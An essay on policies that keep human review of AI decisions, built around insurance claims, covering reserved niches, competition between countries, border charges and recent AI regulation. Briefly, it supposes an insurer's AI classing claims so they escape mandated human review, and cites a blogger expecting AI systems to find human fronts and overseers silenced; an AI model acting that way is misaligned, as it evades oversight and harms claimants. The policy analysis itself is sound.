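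Reserving a small share of insurance claims for people can be enough to keep their skills alive. Suppose a country's insurers settle 100 million claims a year. Reserving 1% for human review at two minutes each would employ about twenty people, which is probably too few to support training courses, rival employers and a supply of experienced managers. Reserving 5% would employ about a hundred, which might be enough. Reviewers also have to reach their own view of each claim, or the only skill preserved will be agreeing with the AI.

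A niche reserved for humans can be far smaller if it only has to provide a comparison for judging AI-run services. Suppose that, as in the liability example, unreviewed systems get one claim in a hundred wrong and careful reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Experts who re-examined 3,000 claims of each kind would find about 30 wrong decisions among the unreviewed claims and 12 among the reviewed ones. Samples of that size would detect a difference this large about four times in five. The two groups of claims would have to be alike, so a regulator should assign claims to the niche at random. If customers chose for themselves, those with complicated claims might prefer a person, which would make human review look worse than it is. The comparison also requires people skilled enough to tell which decisions were wrong.

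Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour. A 5% niche hardly creates such a need, so it would do little to preserve people's economic weight. At $1 a claim, reviewing five million claims costs $5 million a year, in an industry that takes in $1 billion. If the hundred reviewers went on strike, the other 95 million claims would go through as usual. Even reviewing every claim would cost only a tenth of the industry's revenue. To give people the kind of bargaining power at stake in worries about disempowerment, a niche would have to reserve whole jobs across much of the economy. At that size it would work like a universal mandate and cost about as much.

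### Who decides what belongs inside

Reserving work for humans requires someone to decide which cases qualify, and the organisations that delegate to AI may well make that decision. If the law reserves claims on uninhabitable homes for humans, an insurer's AI can inspect the photographs and conclude that a house with a ruined kitchen and no heating is habitable. It can also offer the family a quick settlement before anyone has classified the claim, much as most lawsuits end before they reach a jury. People may be glad to accept the money. The law would still reserve these claims for humans, but fewer would be classified that way every year.

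Reserving claims by something insurers can't influence, such as the last digit of a policy number, could avoid this problem. Random reservation would also provide the fair comparison. But voters would probably find it odd to assign human adjusters by policy number, whereas reserving the gravest cases has an obvious justification.

Lobbying can expand a niche as well as shrink it. In a 2013 paper, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that American workers with licences earned about 18% more than similar workers without them. Part of this difference probably comes from restricted competition, which gives members of a profession reason to defend their reserved tasks whether or not the public benefits. They defend the niche more strongly than the customers who benefit from review, most of whom never think about it. But they may also discredit the niche, since opponents can describe every reserved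 task as a privilege.

The larger a niche reserved for humans, the more delegators would gain by opening it to AI. If the niche covered 5% of 100 million claims, dropping review would save insurers $5 million a year in total, which may not be worth a public fight. At 50%, it would save them $50 million. A niche large enough to matter economically would therefore attract much more determined opponents than one that only preserved a few skills and a fair comparison.

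## Competition between countries and erosion over time

A national rule requiring insurers to keep human reviewers doesn't apply in neighbouring countries. If the country's economy then grows more slowly than its neighbour's, the country faces selection much as firms do, and the protection may not last.

### The case for a single authority

Bostrom thinks that no purely local remedy can solve this problem. A local power can favour the less productive types among its own people, but this reduces its output, so powers that care only about output outperform it. In the long run the protective power becomes marginal, dies out or drops its policy. It may drop the policy much sooner, because a government that expects to fall behind has reason to cut its protections before any rival overtakes it.

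He concludes that only a "singleton" could control the process, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It would have no outside competitor to penalise it for sacrificing output. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of the leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere shared and enforced. It could be minimal, and it would not have to ban experiments, because it could step in later if one turned out badly.

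The Price equation shows how selection can work at two levels at once. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies it to firms that contain both human and AI agents:

$$\overline{w}\,\Delta\overline{\pi} = \mathrm{Cov}_g(w^g,\pi^g) + \mathbb{E}_g\left[\mathrm{Cov}_i(w^g_i,\pi^g_i)\right]$$

The first term on the right measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them. The equation also applies to countries if $\pi$ is the share of claims that insurers delegate and $w$ is the factor by which their business grows in a year. Bars mark world averages.

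Suppose two countries each handle 1,000 claims a year. One requires human review of every claim. The other has no such rule, and its insurers delegate 100 claims to AI. As in the running example, reviewed business grows 10% a year and delegated business 20%. After a year, the delegated share of the world's claims has risen from 5% to about 5.4%. About 95% of that rise comes from the growth of delegation within the unregulated country, and the rest from that country growing slightly faster than the regulated one. Once the unregulated country delegates everything, the within-country term is zero. The world's delegated share still rises, because the unregulated country now grows 20% a year and the regulated one 10%. The regulated country still reviews every claim, but it handles a shrinking share of the world's claims.

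Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, which may fall behind in defence, economic planning and diplomacy if they rely on people where rivals rely on AI. They recommend limits on AI influence but think these will mostly be stopgaps. Limits usually mean forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more firms gain by getting round them. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

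The blogger thezvi is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects AI systems to find people willing to front for them, and human overseers to stop arguing once they know they could lose their jobs for slowing things down. He also thinks countries would find it much harder to limit the use of AI than to pause its development. That seems right as far as verification goes, because a few companies make the most advanced chips, whereas staff in any office can stop reading their files and leave them to AI.

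### Three ways to escape competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. It left early farmers more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but it supported larger populations, which then won the fights over land. He treats a singleton as one of three possible ways to avoid an evolutionary future.

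A world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that bring a competitive advantage. Strong coordination among many independent actors could do the same. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, where licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots, moved along one spot a day and policed the system themselves. His global example is the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

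The remaining possibility is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a community ignore its competitors without losing control of its future. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands had this advantage as long as farming peoples could not reach them by sea.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no strong coordination}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

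where each probability assumes that the earlier ways out have failed. Assadi gives no figures. Someone who put them at 80%, 70% and 60% would have to accept a probability of at least 34%, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first.

The bound is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and Assadi gives a reason to doubt that competition always wins. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer and thinks the restrictions make those countries less competitive. He offers two reasons why such choices survive today, neither of which has to last: most people live far above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate practices that suit one period badly.

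Coordination also requires countries to check on one another. The CFC treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Air samples helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Air sampling could not detect AI decisions that no one reviewed.

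Assadi mentions a proposal that treaty members deposit money and forfeit it if they cheat. The deposits would strengthen a treaty on human review only if somebody could establish who had cheated.

### Whether protective countries really shrink

In the two-country example, countries behave like the insurers and reinvest everything they earn. Real countries consume most of what they produce, so they can pay for review without investing less.

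Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output and grows 2% a year, and that having people review important decisions costs 1% of output. If its people cover this cost by consuming less, the country still grows as fast as its rivals. If they invest less instead, and growth is proportional to investment, growth falls to 1.92% a year. After a century the country's economy is about 7.5% smaller than it would have been, which is far from extinction. But if AI raised growth to 20% a year, the same cut in investment would produce that loss in about twelve years and halve the country's relative size in a century. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger if AI greatly speeds up growth.

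War is also different because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, even if the approval costs little. Losing a war can end a country's independence within a year.

Competition over company taxes is a useful guide to how governments behave when they fear falling behind. The average official tax rate on company profits fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% today, largely because governments wanted to attract or keep investment. They seem to have cut rates in anticipation of losing it. Yet rates are still well above zero, and the richer countries collect at least as large a share of national income from the tax as they did in 1980.

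In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%. The United States later objected and threatened retaliation, and in January 2026 the group agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main cross-border rules. The agreement survives, but it does not fully apply to the largest economy.

### Charging for unreviewed work at the border

A country can also protect its reviewing insurers from foreign competitors. Suppose it charges $1 for each unreviewed claim, including claims that foreign firms handle for its residents. The table gives the cost of handling one claim with the charge.

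| | Reviewing firm at home | Delegating firm at home | Delegating firm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer at home | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Customer abroad, charge follows the place of work | $9 | $9 | $8 |
| Customer abroad, charge follows the customer | $9 | $8 | $8 |

The charge gives parity in the home market under either design. If it applies where the work is done, home firms can't export, because both ways of handling a claim cost them $9 and foreign rivals pay $8. If the price abroad settled at $8.50, they would lose 50 cents on every claim sold there. If the charge applies where the customer is, home firms can keep their foreign business, but only by delegating it. Paying exporters $1 for each reviewed claim would also save the reviewers' jobs, but other countries would probably call it an export subsidy and retaliate.

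The design that follows the customer weakens Bostrom's argument, because a country that adopts it gives up the savings from delegation only on its own claims, and its exporters compete on equal terms. The remaining cost is a form of consumption, like buying expensive food.

#### What happened with carbon

Governments that tax carbon emissions worry about the same thing. Economists measure leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies, mostly based on economic models, and found average leakage of 14% without a border charge on importers and 6% with one.

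Leakage has been hard to find in actual trade. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 that the EU's carbon market had shifted manufacturing emissions abroad, and Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found none within more than a thousand multinational companies in 2022. But the carbon price was low for most of the period they studied, and the EU gave heavy industry many of its permits for free. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, however, estimated in 2015 that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, led countries with binding targets to import about 8% more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them.

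A requirement for human review would probably push work abroad faster than regulation pushes out steelmaking. A steelworks takes years and billions of euros to replace, whereas an insurer can move its claims handling by sending the files to a server in another country.

Since January 2026 the EU has charged for the carbon emitted in making some imports, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €75, the full charge is €150. The charge phases in as the EU withdraws free permits. A foreign plant that matches the EU's benchmark pays for only 2.5% of its emissions in 2026, or about €4 per tonne of steel, and for all of them from 2034. European steelmakers get no rebate on exports, which is the gap in the insurance example. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a temporary fund for producers at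 risk of leakage. It also proposed extending the charge to about 180 products with a high steel or aluminium content, partly because manufacturers abroad can avoid a charge on steel by exporting finished machines instead.

#### Why hidden AI use is harder to measure

A border authority can estimate emissions without trusting the producer. A blast furnace needs a known amount of coal for each tonne of iron, inspectors can compare fuel purchases with output, and the EU publishes default values for importers who lack data. Checking whether anyone reviewed a claims decision is harder, because the decision can read the same either way and doesn't pass through customs.

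The authority could presume that every imported decision lacked review unless the firm proved otherwise. That puts the burden of proof on the right party, but signatures and time records are as easy to fake abroad as at home. Fictitious claims with planted errors work better, because an authority can send them to a foreign insurer as easily as to a domestic one. They can't detect delegation earlier in the supply chain, for example where a foreign supplier's software sets the fraud scores that a home insurer relies on. Imported finished machines raise the same problem, but there the authority can at least weigh the steel.

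A foreign firm might respond by assigning its few human reviewers to the countries that check. Steelmakers can similarly send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which defeats the purpose of Europe's climate policy because carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant emits it. But a wrongly refused claim mostly harms the claimant, so a country whose residents get human reviewers has achieved much of what it wanted. National review rules should therefore be easier to sustain politically than national climate policy.

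### Markets that export their rules

Some rules spread because foreign firms adopt them voluntarily, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A firm that must meet strict rules to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people may find it simpler to meet them everywhere. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign firms that sell in the EU, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

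As with purchasing rules, the effect depends on how much it costs a firm to treat customers differently. When the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so the rules no longer covered them. Insurers can separate claims cheaply, so they seem more likely to do what Facebook did. Training and software design might still spread, since a firm that has built a good screen for its European reviewers could use it elsewhere at almost no cost.

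Review can also spread without any rule where it saves firms more than it costs. If each mistake in the liability example cost the insurer itself $200, for instance because it had paid a fraudulent bill, a reviewer would save it $1.20 a claim and cost $1. Insurers that delegated would then lose market share in every country, and firms would have a financial reason to review claims even if no government required it.

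Some firms have found that they automated too much. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had publicised how many customer-service agents its chatbot replaced. It began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered quality. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts the same year, after a voice bot failed to reduce its staff's workload as expected. Both cases concern customer service, and neither shows whether the company grew faster afterwards.

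Savings of this kind also shrink as AI improves. If the software's error rate halves, the reviewer saves only 60 cents a claim but still costs $1.

### The parity charge rises as AI gets cheaper

A charge that gives parity today may not do so in ten years. Suppose handling a claim costs $9 with review and $8 without, and the cost without review then falls to $5. The parity charge rises from $1 to $4, and other measures have to grow with it.

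| | Unreviewed handling costs $8 | Unreviewed handling costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge needed for parity | $1 | $4 |
| Extra that customers must pay for a labelled claim | $1 | $4 |
| Extra cost to a government that buys reviewed claims at cost | 12.5% | 80% |
| Saving from a 10-cent signature, under a rule requiring review | $0.90 | $3.90 |
| Fine that deters fake reviews if inspectors catch one in 200 | $180 | $780 |

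If lawmakers leave the charge at $1, delegating firms earn $4 a claim and grow 40% a year. They go from a tenth of the market to half in about nine years, compared with seven without any charge. Even regular revision can lag, because if the cost falls steadily from $8 to $5 over ten years, a $1 charge is $1.68 too small after five. Lawmakers could tie the charge to the price of unreviewed claims handling in countries that allow it, which is public, unlike firms' costs.

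A mandate needs no such revision, but it becomes more expensive to keep as AI gets cheaper. Customers pay an extra $1 a claim for the rule when AI costs $8, and an extra $4 when it costs $5. Kulveit and colleagues describe this mechanism, and it affects voters as well as firms.

How far the gap widens depends on why AI gets cheaper. If the software that drafts decisions falls in price, reviewing insurers can buy it too, so their cost drops to $6 and the parity charge stays at $1. The gap reaches $4 only if the savings come from something a reviewing firm can't copy, such as settling claims in seconds without waiting for a person. The actual gap will probably fall between the two, so the rise from $1 to $4 is the pessimistic case.

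Human review may also become more expensive. If wages double as the economy grows, two minutes of a reviewer's time will cost $2 instead of $1. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and firms will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, even before AI has replaced them. A country could then require competent reviewers but have too few people trained for the job.

### Who can afford to lobby

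A measure that falls short of parity also leaves its opponents with growing profits. Suppose the $1 charge is in place after the cost has fallen to $5, and delegating insurers handle one million claims a year while reviewing insurers handle nine million. Delegating insurers then earn $4 million a year and reviewing insurers $9 million. The delegators' profits overtake the reviewers' after a little over three years, when they still handle only a fifth of all claims. They can then outspend the firms that want to keep the charge, and repeal would save them $1 a claim.

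A full parity charge from the start would have held both groups to $1 a claim, leaving the delegators with a tenth of the industry's profits. This favours setting a high charge early, although a high charge also gives its opponents more reason to fight it at once. The charge also does not affect the companies that sell the AI, which earn money in many industries. In August 2025, investors and executives in the American AI industry launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. In early 2026, however, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

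Influence can also work through public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to shape government policy and popular attitudes to smoking. They warn that using one institution to restrain another may only move the problem. People who depend on the state to protect their economic position have more to lose if companies capture the state.

### Rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

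The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI is the clearest recent test of these arguments. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, citing Europe's competitiveness. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a postponement in November. The Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June 2026 and described the postponement's aims as simpler rules and more legal certainty, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

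The official reason for the change was mainly that technical standards were late, so a government with no foreign rivals might also have waited. The change is therefore weak evidence that governments give way to competition.

A better test will come in 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had proposed linking the start date to the standards being ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If they postpone the duties again after the standards are ready, late standards can't have been the whole reason for the delay. The pressure to postpone will probably persist. Raposo, who thinks that the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

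The same law weakened some provisions and strengthened others. Firms no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support this, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. This weakens human review, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the system can't correct it. But the law also gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect premises, demand records and impose fines. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new bans from December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

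| Place and date | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2025 | Firms may make more kinds of significant decision without a person, if people can contest them | Economic growth and simpler rules |
| United States, July 2025 | Senate votes 99 to 1 against a block on state AI laws | States' right to protect residents |
| United States, December 2025 | President Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | Cost of differing state rules, and the race with rival countries |
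| South Korea, January 2026 | AI law takes effect, with no fines for at least a year | Time for firms to prepare |
| EU, July 2026 | High-risk duties postponed, some abusive uses banned | Late standards, costs to firms, protection of rights |

Governments have mostly kept or added rules that cost ordinary businesses little, such as the EU's bans on abusive images, and delayed or softened those that would change how firms work. New York's repeal of its human-review condition and California's narrowed law on dismissals fit this pattern, which is what we would expect if the stopgap argument is right. But five or six cases chosen because they made news can't establish a trend, and the reasons governments give are not reliable evidence of their motives. A government may cite foreign rivals to justify a change that domestic firms wanted for their own reasons.

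### The danger of a global authority

A singleton would remove competition between countries, but Bostrom warns that it could bring a permanent, global and oppressive regime. He leaves open which policies make sense now, even if a singleton turns out to be the only way to avoid the worst outcome.

Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. A totalitarian state today has neighbours whose people visibly live better, and it falls behind them if it stagnates. A world state would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely, and avoiding all change would help its rulers stay in power. A world authority could protect human review, just as it could protect a secret police, because no outside rival would be gaining on it.

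Enforcement adds to the danger, because the authority would need access to working records in every firm on earth to know whether people were really reading files. Bostrom expects advances in surveillance to make a singleton easier to create.

Protecting claimants is clearly not enough on its own to justify the risk of a world government. A country can correct most wrong refusals with appeals and fines, and even a complete failure to do so would be reversible. The case for a world government is stronger if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could permanently lose their influence over institutions, because failure would then be irreversible with or without one. But there would still need to be reason to think that a world government would be more likely to prevent that loss than to cause it. Assadi suspects that people can do little about competition on this scale and finds multilateral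 coordination more promising than world government.

An agreement among a few large markets to charge for unreviewed work from outside would be less durable than a singleton, because any member could leave. Some unreviewed work would escape the charge, and the rules would need revising as AI got cheaper. But the agreement would also be safer than a singleton, because a member whose citizens disliked the rules could change its own or leave.

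A world authority would have one advantage over today's governments, since no rival could press it to replace its officials with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which has limited what governments can do to their own people. A world authority could keep human soldiers and police without falling behind a rival, but if it chose to replace them with machines, no other power could stop it.
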